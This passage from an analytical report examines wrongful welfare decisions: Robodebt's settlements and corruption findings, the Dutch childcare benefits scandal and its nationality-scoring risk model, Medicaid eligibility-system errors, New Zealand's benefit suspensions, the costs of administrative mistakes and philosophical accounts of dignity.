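These totals do not show how many people owed nothing. The debts were invalid because the government had not proved them, but some of the people may have been overpaid. In the class action, the government argued that this was true of four of the six lead applicants. About 202,000 other people in the class action had debts that the department had largely calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and Murphy thought their claims were weak. Matching tax data therefore did uncover real overpayments. Michigan reopened its fraud findings and counted how many failed,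 but Australia cancelled averaged debts as a group, so it has no equivalent of Michigan's 93%.

The Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from Robodebt and was confident that there had been others, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. The mothers of Rhys Cauzzo, who died at 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, who died at 22, gave evidence. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the finding that the deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases but never to a systemic review of the scheme.

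Many of the 680 people who filed objections to the first settlement described financial hardship, anxiety, and shame at being branded welfare cheats. They were about 0.1% of the class and had chosen to write, so their accounts do not establish how common such distress was. Unlike a Michigan finding, a Robodebt was not formally an accusation of fraud, but the government had announced the scheme together with a welfare-fraud taskforce that included federal police. The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals" and found that actual welfare fraud was minuscule.

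### What happened to the officials

When Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a blunder over a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained far more documents and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

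The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six officials referred to it over Robodebt, saying that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

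The watchdog cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the watchdog blamed the departments' shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise the advice was misleading. The Royal Commission had blamed him for not asking, but the two findings are compatible because failing to make an obvious inquiry is not necessarily corrupt.

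Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. Key admissions made during it cannot be used in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). ACOSS (2026), the council that wrote to the minister in 2016, said the findings would be devastating for victims.

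### Refunds and compensation

The government began refunding averaged debts in July 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose the claim for the return of the money. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, was the lead applicant in the class action. The government settled it that November for a further A$112 million, including legal costs, to be shared among about 394,000 people. The average payment was less than A$300. The payments were in effect interest on the money the government had held, and did not compensate people for distress. When Justice Murphy approved the deal the following June, he judged the negligence claims, including the one for distress, to be weak.

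The documents that the Royal Commission made public changed the legal position. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they at least recklessly risked causing harm. The two sides reached a new settlement in July 2025, before the appeal hearing, and the government admitted no liability.

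On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court set aside its approval of the first settlement, with both sides' consent, and approved A$475 million in additional compensation. The government will also pay up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". He thought the case for misfeasance was strongest from 2017, when the problems were well known, but the claim never went to trial.

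People who paid money towards an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof, unless a later recalculation showed they owed at least as much as they had paid. Others with averaged debts can get A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Bereaved relatives can claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments were due to run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028.

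SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. Besides refunding money it should not have taken, the government has agreed to pay up to A$660 million, not counting the costs of running and undoing the scheme.

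About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, fewer than a third of the number who had averaged debts. The first settlement had not required registration, and one objector warned that many vulnerable people would not realise the new one did. Another pointed out that claimants had to prove harm from a time when many could not afford a doctor. Beach approved the arrangement because small fixed payments spare most people a full assessment. But people who missed the notice will get nothing from the new settlement, and those with the most serious injuries must find medical evidence of harm caused by a debt letter years ago.

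## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare allowance and treated many of them as cheats. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the junior finance minister's progress report on redress, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). The tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm, which people often blame for the scandal, but only to choose whom to check. Parents lost their money because of a harsh reading of the law, and many could not repay in affordable instalments because of an official label.

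The allowance covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, and the parents pay the rest. Toeslagen (Benefits), a department of the tax authority, pays the allowance in monthly advances based on the parents' own estimates and settles the amount after the year ends. It can cover more than 90% of the cost for low-income parents, so the state sends thousands of euros a year to people with few savings before it knows exactly what they are due.

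That design is open to abuse. In 2013 Dutch television revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim other allowances, and parliament demanded tougher checks. Tax officials formed a team to pursue "facilitators", such as childminding agencies they suspected of helping parents file false claims.

### A model that scored nationality

From 2013 the Benefits department used a risk-scoring model, trained on the department's past decisions, to choose which applications staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff had no information about why an application had scored high. The model was separate from SyRI, a Dutch system for linking government records, which a court stopped in 2020.

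The model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The department had a reason to check foreign parents' residence status, because they need lawful residence to qualify, but that did not justify treating foreign nationality as a sign of error. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

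The regulator also found discrimination outside the model, where staff used nationality to search for organised fraud. After receiving fraud signals about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they queried the records of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The department had also kept the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens on record years after it should have deleted them.

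Selecting applications for checks by nationality can make foreign parents look more error-prone than Dutch parents even when they aren't. Suppose 5% of applications from each group contain errors, and staff check 10% of the Dutch applications and 20% of the foreign ones. For every 1,000 applications from each group, staff will find about five errors among the Dutch parents and ten among the foreign parents. Amnesty warned that a model trained on its own results could reinforce such a bias.

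### How a small gap cost a whole year's allowance

Once staff checked a file, the parent had to prove what the care cost and that they had paid their own share. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered 90% of that, and the parent could show payments of only €800 towards the remaining €1,000. The parent would then have proven €9,800 of the cost.

| How the department treats the missing €200 | Allowance the parent keeps | Amount to repay |
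|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the proven cost | €8,820 | €180 |
| All or nothing | €0 | €9,000 |

Under the department's all-or-nothing method, a missing signature on a childcare contract could lead to the same demand for full repayment as a missing payment. Parents had usually received the care and paid the childminder, so they had to repay thousands of euros that they no longer had. When officials examined several years at once, the debts added up.

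Parents who went to court generally lost. For years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the law left the department no choice. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position, ruling that the department had to base the allowance on the costs a parent could prove and, before reclaiming money, consider whether the consequences would be disproportionate. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, so the earlier harshness had come from how the law was interpreted. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

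The argument for strictness was that requiring parents to pay a share of the bill discourages them from agreeing a false price with a childminder and splitting the allowance. A parent who cannot show any payment may have done this, which is a reason to investigate a missing €200. But if the investigation finds no false price, the state has lost only €180.

### The label of intent or gross negligence

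Parents who could not repay a debt at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan, which let them pay what they could afford for two years. The tax authority usually did not collect the rest. Parents whom officials had labelled as showing "intent or gross negligence" could not get such a plan.

A parent who owed €9,000 for each of three years would have had to pay €1,125 a month to clear the debt in two years. The authority could also withhold other allowances, such as those for rent and health insurance, and take part of the parent's wages.

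Officials often applied the label without good evidence of what the parent had known or meant, much as Michigan's agency inferred intent from an unanswered form. Wrongful use of the label is now one of three official grounds for recognising a parent as a victim, along with biased treatment by the department and overly harsh application of the law (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026).

### Which harms would have happened without the model?

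| If the tax authority had not... | Parents would still have faced... |
|---|---|
| used the risk model | whole-year debts and the label whenever staff checked them for another reason |
| read the law as all or nothing | discriminatory checks, and allowances that officials stopped without examining the case |
| used the label | whole-year debts, but with a chance of an affordable plan |

The best-known group of cases arose without a model. In 2014 officials stopped the allowances of about 300 parents because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The officials asked for documents, declared them incomplete and often did not tell parents what was missing. Investigators in such cases assumed in advance that about 80% of the parents were cheating, and an official who held that assumption would tend to read an incomplete file as proof of fraud.

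The government's criteria for compensating parents also direct attention to what happened after selection. To decide whether the department was biased against a parent, assessors consider five things, which the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) listed in a letter in July:

- stopping the allowance without examining the individual case
- demanding too many documents
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation
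- failing to ask again when information was missing
- refusing or cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity

None of them concerns how the parent came to be checked. The redress figures therefore cannot show how many victims the model had picked.

The model itself still did harm. It sent more foreign parents into a process that could ruin them, and being singled out for one's nationality is an injury even if the check finds nothing. A fairer model, which Amsterdam later tried to build for its welfare checks, would have distributed the checks differently, but failing one would have been just as dangerous. Under a proportionate rule, the same biased selection would have left the parent in the example with a bill for €180.

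### The warnings and the government's resignation

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the Eindhoven families. That March, Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer in the Benefits department and now the junior minister in charge of redress, had advised that the department had acted unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, which became public only in 2020.

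Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, along with the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In November 2019 an official committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the Eindhoven investigation.

A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials in public. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised the tax authority for judging parents as a group, and ministers for giving parliament late and incomplete information. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the law's harsh application for years.

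Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was due two months later, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers until a new government took over. Rutte's party won the most seats and he returned as prime minister. Also in January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

### Children placed outside the home

In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands reported that 1,115 children of recognised victims had been placed in foster or residential care between 2015 and 2020. The figure rose to 1,675 the next spring and later passed 2,000. Each new count covered a longer period and more recognised parents, so the increases do not show that the authorities had begun to remove more children.

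The statisticians obtained the counts by matching records of recognised parents with records of children in care. They did not examine why a court had ordered a placement or whether debt had played a part. Some of these children would have gone into care anyway. Low-income families, whom the scandal hit hardest, also have more contact with child protection services for other reasons.

In November 2022 Statistics Netherlands found that child protection measures were more common among victims' families than among families in general, but no more common than among otherwise similar families. This is evidence against the claim that the scandal caused most of the out-of-home placements. Debt could still have been the deciding factor in particular families, because a small number of such cases might not show up in an average. The comparison group may also have included victims who had not yet come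 forward, which would make the two groups look more alike.

In 2025 a commission led by Mariëtte Hamer published a report on the out-of-home placements of children, with a title that means "Legacy of Injustice". The government's response, described in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), treats the wrongful debts and the later state intervention in these families as cumulative harms. That view does not depend on whether the debts caused the intervention.

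Courts can examine what caused the harm one family at a time. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The ruling concerns only that parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, MPs from three parties, have asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

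### What parents have received

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress. Applicants went through a quick test and then a full assessment, in which a case handler studied the records and heard the parent's account. The quick test turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all parents recognised, according to Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the parliamentary finance committee.

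A recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The formula returns the amount the parent wrongly lost and adds 25% of it, plus €500 for every half-year between the first bad news from the department and the final assessment. If the case of the parent with the €9,000 debt lasted from 2014 to 2024, the formula would add €2,250 for the 25% and €10,000 for the 20 half-years. The total would be €21,250, so the parent would get the minimum instead. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum, and the average was about €40,400.

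The government had spent about €6.9 billion on redress by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was compensation under the minimum payment and the full assessment. It has also cancelled parents' public debts, paid off private ones, funded help from municipalities and run an organisation that employed more than 2,300 full-time staff at its peak. The total budget is €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent, though some of this money goes to children and former partners.

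Parents who suffered further losses, such as a home or a career, can claim more compensation. Over 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 claims in total. Only about 3,300 had been settled by March. Under the original procedure, in which a commission assessed each loss, the remaining claims would have taken another ten to twenty years. Claims now start from fixed amounts for each kind of loss. Parents can apply through a government website, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out a sum with them.

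The government aims to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027. Four out of five parents choose the foundation SGH, although the website can make an offer in a third of the time, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may well prefer not to deal with the state that wrongly accused them. SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September but needed to settle at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it was handling in mid-2026 would take until mid-2028, even if no more arrived.

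By October the government was expected to miss its target, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). Judges have struggled to speed up decisions. By the end of 2025 they had ordered the redress organisation 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, almost four in five. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that fines for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

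### Did the state compensate too many people?

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without really being victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Its report drew on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos. The figure would be nearly half of the parents recognised as victims, and at €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

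The dispute is about letters asking parents for documents. The department had cut or cancelled many allowances because its files showed no reply from the parent. In 2020 the redress organisation believed that no reliable record of older letters existed, so it adopted a rule that assessors would accept a parent's account if the parent denied receiving a letter and staff could not find a copy. The state now bore the consequences of missing records, which had fallen on parents during the scandal.

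In the summer of 2024 officials received a specific report of a register of letters sent and replies received, and government auditors examined it. *NRC* reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored earlier internal warnings about the generous rule, and that this had delayed help for real victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry says it considered the warnings each time and kept the policy, with at most small changes, because nobody had shown that a reliable register existed.

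Palmen called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete. She told parliament in July that the register shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. This is hard to reconcile with her March letter, in which she wrote that the register also recorded replies. Her other objections are stronger. Staff did not always record documents that parents handed in at an office, so a missing reply does not prove that a parent stayed silent. Assessors also stopped looking for other grounds once they had recognised a parent because of a missing letter, so some of the 20,000 may qualify on those grounds.

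Nobody can establish the real number without repeating the full assessments, which Palmen refuses to do. She argues that this would be impractical, delay everyone else and put parents through the uncertainty again. Parents can keep the money unless they knowingly obtained it without being entitled to it. The government has been stricter about further claims. It no longer assumes that the debt caused later losses if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years. The exceptions are cases where the allowance stopped while the child was still in care, the problem lasted at least a year or the family lived at or below the subsistence level.

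Officials now use the register in objections, appeals and civil cases. Two parents who both say a letter never came may therefore be treated differently. One whose assessment is final keeps the compensation, while one still contesting a refusal may face a record the department once believed did not exist.

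## What does a wrongful decision cost, and who pays?

If the state wrongly stops the restaurant cook's SNAP benefits of $300 a month, the government keeps the money, so the mistake looks like a saving in its accounts. But the cook's loss outweighs the taxpayers' gain, because $300 matters more to her than to the average taxpayer. The mistake also causes harm that benefits nobody, such as late fees, missed treatment, hours on the phone and, in the worst cases, the bankruptcies and broken families of the three scandals.

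### Why amount and duration both matter

Households pay for their most urgent needs first, so a poor household that loses $300 has to give up something more important than a rich one does. Economists often represent this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes the harm from taking x dollars out of a monthly income of c equal to ln(c) − ln(c − x). The harm from losing $300 is then 0.36 for a household living on $1,000 a month and 0.06, about a sixth as much, for one living on $5,000. The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and another curve would give another ratio, but the poorer household is harmed more on any curve where each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before.

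How long a wrongful decision lasts matters because poor households have little to fall back on. Suppose the cook has $250 in savings. In the first month she spends it all and eats more cheaply. After that she buys groceries with rent money, and her landlord charges $50 for each late payment.

| | Agency corrects the mistake after one month | Agency corrects it after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits withheld | $300 | $1,200 |
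| Gap left after her savings, before fees | $50 | $950 |
| Late fees | $0 | $150 |
| Still missing after full back payment | $0 | $150 |

The second mistake lasts four times as long and leaves a gap 19 times as large. These ratios understate the difference, because a landlord who has waited three months for the rent may start an eviction, and a back payment in the fifth month may come too late to stop it.

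Back payment does even less for someone who has lost health insurance. *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* (Pradhan and Liss, KFF Health News) describes the case of DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Tennessee. In 2019 the state's new eligibility system filled in an address where she had never lived and sent her paperwork there. Her family lost Medicaid for nearly two months, and a hospital canceled her scheduled surgeries. Davis regained coverage, but she testified that she became pregnant before she could rebook them. She then developed preeclampsia, a leading cause of maternal death, and doctors had to induce labor. Nobody can know how her health would have fared if the surgeries had gone ahead, and a single case can't show how often a lapse in coverage leads to illness. But Davis's case does show why the number of days without insurance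 is a poor measure of the damage.

### The work of putting it right

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the costs of dealing with government into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and what it requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and travel. Psychological costs include stress, loss of control and stigma. People bear all three when they apply, and a wrongful decision imposes them again.

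Marie Noon lived with the effects of a wrongful Medicaid denial for about five months, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a July 2026 report with KFF Health News. Noon, a 48-year-old in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. After losing her private insurance, she applied in August 2025 to Freedom to Work, a Medicaid program for disabled adults who have jobs. The state turned her down in September with a notice that said she was not disabled and gave incorrect income information. The two mistakes were probably linked, because Medicaid counts only half the earnings of some disabled people. Once the system failed to register her disability, it applied the wrong formula and found that she earned too much.

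When Noon called the state, the workers she reached had not heard of the program. She appealed repeatedly, hunted for discount coupons and paid hundreds of dollars for her prescriptions, never sure whether the next one would cost $50 or $500. She often wanted to give up. The state approved her in January. Other people also bore some of the burden. Her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down, and Anastassia Kolosova, a lawyer at the nonprofit Disability Rights Michigan, worked on her case.

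Kolosova blames the state's eligibility system, Bridges, which the consulting firm Deloitte has run under contracts worth roughly $768 million since 2006. Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of Medicaid to disabled people, and the state says it knows of no widespread problem. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon. Kolosova hears of perhaps two or three such denials a month. That is too few to establish a general fault, but many people who are wrongly denied will never find a disability lawyer.

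An earlier Michigan problem is better documented. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers told the state that people who had long received Medicaid because of a disability were ending up in Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. In January 2025 the state changed Bridges so that it has to consider every other kind of coverage before Plan First. The state says the change was not made to correct a system error, but it would prevent the mistake the lobbyist described.

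Contacts also affect how long it takes to correct a wrongful decision. In Florida, lawyers can often restore an eligible person's Medicaid by writing directly to the state agency's general counsel, a route most residents don't know exists, according to KFF Health News. They have helped Rose, an immigrant who speaks no English. The Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida's Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* reports that the state denied her coverage for not being a citizen, although she was one. She appealed but considered giving up because the system frightened her.

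More people may soon face this kind of work. A 2025 federal law tightens the rules for Medicaid and SNAP, and states are rushing to update the computer systems that will apply it. Many of the Medicaid restrictions exempt disabled people, but this helps someone like Noon only if the software has a record of her disability.

### Who leaves when claiming gets harder

A reasonable argument for making benefits take time and effort to claim is that people who need the money least will not bother, so the program will spend more of its budget on those who need it most. The opposing argument is that forms and deadlines are hardest for people who are ill, poorly educated or preoccupied with getting through the week, and these people are often the neediest.

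Indiana unintentionally tested both arguments. In 2006 it awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the work of its welfare caseworkers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. From 2007, online forms and call centers replaced local staff who knew how to help with difficult files. Callers waited a long time, and the new system left less room for mistakes. Performance problems halted the rollout in 2009, after it had reached two-thirds of the state's counties, which had 48% of the caseload.

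Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared enrollment changes in counties that did and did not get the system, using state records on nearly three million recipients linked to tax data. This difference-in-differences design assumes that enrollment in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as it had before the rollout. A year after automation, enrollment was 15% lower in SNAP, 24% lower in cash assistance for families (TANF) and 4% lower in Medicaid than it would have been without automation.

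New enrollments fell by similar proportions in all three programs. The gap between the programs arose because existing recipients left at different rates, fastest in TANF and slowest in Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute much of this to differences in how hard it was to recertify.

Among applicants, the system discouraged the least needy, which supports the case for using burdens to screen people. But among people who already had benefits, those who dropped out tended to have lower incomes, less education, more disabilities and larger benefits per person. Wu and Meyer explain this with a model in which burdens deter people at both extremes of need. People who hardly need help are likely to give up while applying, so few of them remain by recertification, and those who fail then are mostly the people who struggle most.

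The study counts people who were no longer enrolled, some of whom may have stopped qualifying, so it does not give a number of wrongful decisions. Still, people with lower incomes are more likely to qualify, so the pattern at recertification suggests that many lost benefits they were entitled to. The study covers one badly run system during a recession, and a better-run system might make claiming easier.

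Recertification can remove eligible people even without a malfunction. Homonoff and Somerville, in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared SNAP households with interviews scheduled early and late in the month. A late date leaves less time to rebook a missed interview. Households with late dates were over 20% less likely to recertify, although the date is unrelated to whether a household still qualifies. Those who failed to recertify because of a late date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year.

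Losses varied widely around this average because many of these households soon re-enrolled, while a minority stayed off the program for much longer. If three-quarters of them had lost $100 each, for example, the remaining quarter would have to have lost $2,100 each to produce the same average. Because most of the harm falls on the few households that don't come back, an agency that sees most return within weeks could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its deadlines do little harm.

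Some of the harm falls on people who never receive a wrongful decision. Four years after Indiana scrapped the IBM system, Medicaid enrollment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others. Some former recipients may not have known that the process had improved, and others may have heard from relatives or neighbors that applying was hopeless. The enrollment figures can't separate these explanations.

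### What the state pays to undo its mistakes

New Zealand's recent mistakes were small for most of the people affected, yet they took months to find and fix. In 2025 Parliament rushed through a law that requires a review of many benefits at least every 52 weeks. The bill was introduced on 22 May, passed its first two readings that day and became law on 27 June, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). According to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill*, automated decision-making would handle parts of the reviews. Since March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has been reviewing about 330,000 people a year, and it suspends payments if they do not respond in time.

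The ministry wrongly stopped the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, for 16,270 people because the new law failed to protect it for pensioners who missed the deadline. The government had never intended this. A staff member asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Staff, clients and MPs' offices kept asking for three months and were told each time that the system was working as the law required. That was true, which is probably why nobody looked further. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, near the end of the southern winter.

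It had also stopped payments to people who had returned their forms on time. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) explains that the ministry expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. Staff could not keep up, and payments lapsed before they had processed the completed forms. The backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits, who were owed an average of NZ$390, and 11,990 people on supplementary payments, who were owed an average of NZ$140. Some people were in both groups. Others had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing.

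In *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026), Crimp traces both problems to the rushed law. The rush in Parliament explains the missing clause better than it explains the backlog, because the ministry had eight months between the law's passage and the first reviews to forecast the work.

Staff had to go through 51,000 files one by one to find out whom the backlog had hurt. At ten minutes a file, that would take 8,500 hours, or about five years' work for one full-time employee. The arrears came to roughly NZ$2.6 million. The ministry has repaid everyone it identified, but the law does not let it compensate them for anything else. When a parent asked New Zealand's benefits appeal body for compensation for lost time, stress and knock-on financial losses, it ruled that it had no jurisdiction (NZSSAA, 2018).

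A late Winter Energy Payment also cannot help people heat their homes during the months they went without it. How much this matters is uncertain. Hyslop, Riggs and Maré (2022), in *The impact of the 2018 Families Package Winter Energy Payment policy*, estimated that recipients spent more on energy in winter, needed less hardship assistance and were better off on some measures of health, but only a few of these effects were statistically significant.

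The government also lost some credibility. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident that processing delays had not caused anyone to lose their benefits. Just over a week later he apologized because they had, but insisted his statement had been correct when he made it.

Repairs become far more expensive when a government resists them. The Dutch redress budget per recognized parent, for example, is several times what most of those parents receive. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started Michigan's fraud system with the nine years it took to reverse. The state switched off the automatic findings in under two years, so most of the delay was in making amends, and the victims bore the consequences.

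### The costs that agencies do not count

Agencies usually know more about the money they have overpaid than about the money they have withheld. RNZ (2021), New Zealand's public broadcaster, found that the Ministry of Social Development had written off more than 42,000 debts, worth NZ$22.6 million, over five years because it had overpaid people by mistake. The ministry could not say how many people it had underpaid or how much it had paid them in arrears, because nobody collected those figures centrally. Five years later it had to open 51,000 files because it still did not collect the figures centrally.

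Contractors may not know how many cases a defect in their system has affected. In a Florida lawsuit, a Deloitte witness described a defect that may have caused new mothers to lose Medicaid coverage and testified, "I don't know how many cases it impacted", according to KFF Health News. Outside auditors sometimes provide an estimate. The US Government Accountability Office reported that errors in Texas's eligibility system had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid.

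An agency could estimate most of the costs in the table below, at least roughly, but it would need to look beyond its own accounts.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to estimate it | Does it appear in an agency budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits withheld | Claimant | Recheck a random sample of refused and closed cases | Only as lower spending, until the agency repays |
| Late fees, debt and eviction | Claimant, landlord, lenders | Compare credit and court records of people wrongly cut off with those of similar people who kept their benefits | No |
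| Missed treatment and illness | Claimant, hospitals | Compare medical records before and after a lapse in coverage | No, though a public insurer may later pay for sicker patients |
| Time and distress | Claimant, family | Survey people about hours spent and symptoms of distress | No |
| Free help | Charities, legal aid, doctors | Add up the hours in their case records | No |
| Eligible people who give up or never apply | Those people and their families | Compare areas with and without a new system, as Wu and Meyer did | Only as lower spending |
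| Reviews and appeals | State | Record staff hours per case | Yes |
| Refunds, compensation and settlements | State | Use past awards and the number of people affected | Yes, often years later |
| Lost trust | State, future claimants | Survey the public and track applications before and after a failure | No |

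## How can screening injure dignity, and does stigma keep people from claiming?

An agency can wrong a person even when its decision is correct. Suppose the restaurant cook worked extra shifts in March, forgot to report them, and was overpaid $40. The agency sends her a letter headed "fraud inquiry" that gives no figures and asks for bank statements from the children's father, who left two years ago. She owes the money, but she could fairly complain about how the agency treated her. Philosophers and courts call this kind of wrong an injury to dignity. They disagree about what dignity is, so they would fault the letter for different reasons.

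### What dignity could mean

The legal philosopher Waldron (2009) treats dignity as a rank. Law once gave nobles a high standing, and on his view modern law gives it to everyone. People of that rank can answer for themselves. Applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because the person probably has a view about how the rule applies. In a dispute, officials therefore owe the person a hearing, with a chance to present evidence and respond to the other side's, and a decision with reasons that address the arguments made there.

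The cook's letter fails this test because a demand without figures gives her nothing to answer. Michigan's fraud questionnaire failed it more completely, because a claimant who denied fraud had no effect on the result. Waldron has formal hearings in mind, and a hearing to dispute $40 would cost far more than $40. A call to a caseworker who can explain the figure and change it would give the cook much of what Waldron wants.

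Avishai Margalit's *The Decent Society* (1996) calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (Lukes 1997) explains and criticizes his argument. Margalit says an institution humiliates people when it gives them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. It can do this by treating them as animals or machines, by taking away basic control over their lives, or by rejecting them from the human community. His test doesn't depend on whether people feel humiliated or whether officials intended it, so it also applies to decisions made by software. An agency that correctly calculates a debt and then empties the debtor's bank account without warning has taken away control in Margalit's sense.

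Lukes doubts that Margalit's examples share a single wrong, since they range from the hazing of army recruits to the degradation of prisoners in Nazi camps. The phrase "sound reason" also leaves hard cases open, because one claimant may find a fingerprint check insulting and another may find it no worse than unlocking a phone. Lukes prefers a narrower idea, "ascriptive humiliation", which means mistreating people for what they are instead of what they do. The Dutch risk model did this when it treated foreign nationality as a sign of error. Lukes counts the demeaning reason as a harm in addition to whatever the person loses, so a more accurate model that used nationality would still have injured the parents it singled out.

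Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, argues that proving need can itself be humiliating. To qualify for help when jobs are plentiful, an unemployed person has to make a convincing case that employers don't want them, despite their best efforts. Wolff calls this a shameful revelation, and an accurate system does not prevent it, because the claim succeeds only if the humiliating facts are true. Wolff adds that constant demands to justify a claim can suggest that the state does not trust the person, and that officials often treat claimants rudely.

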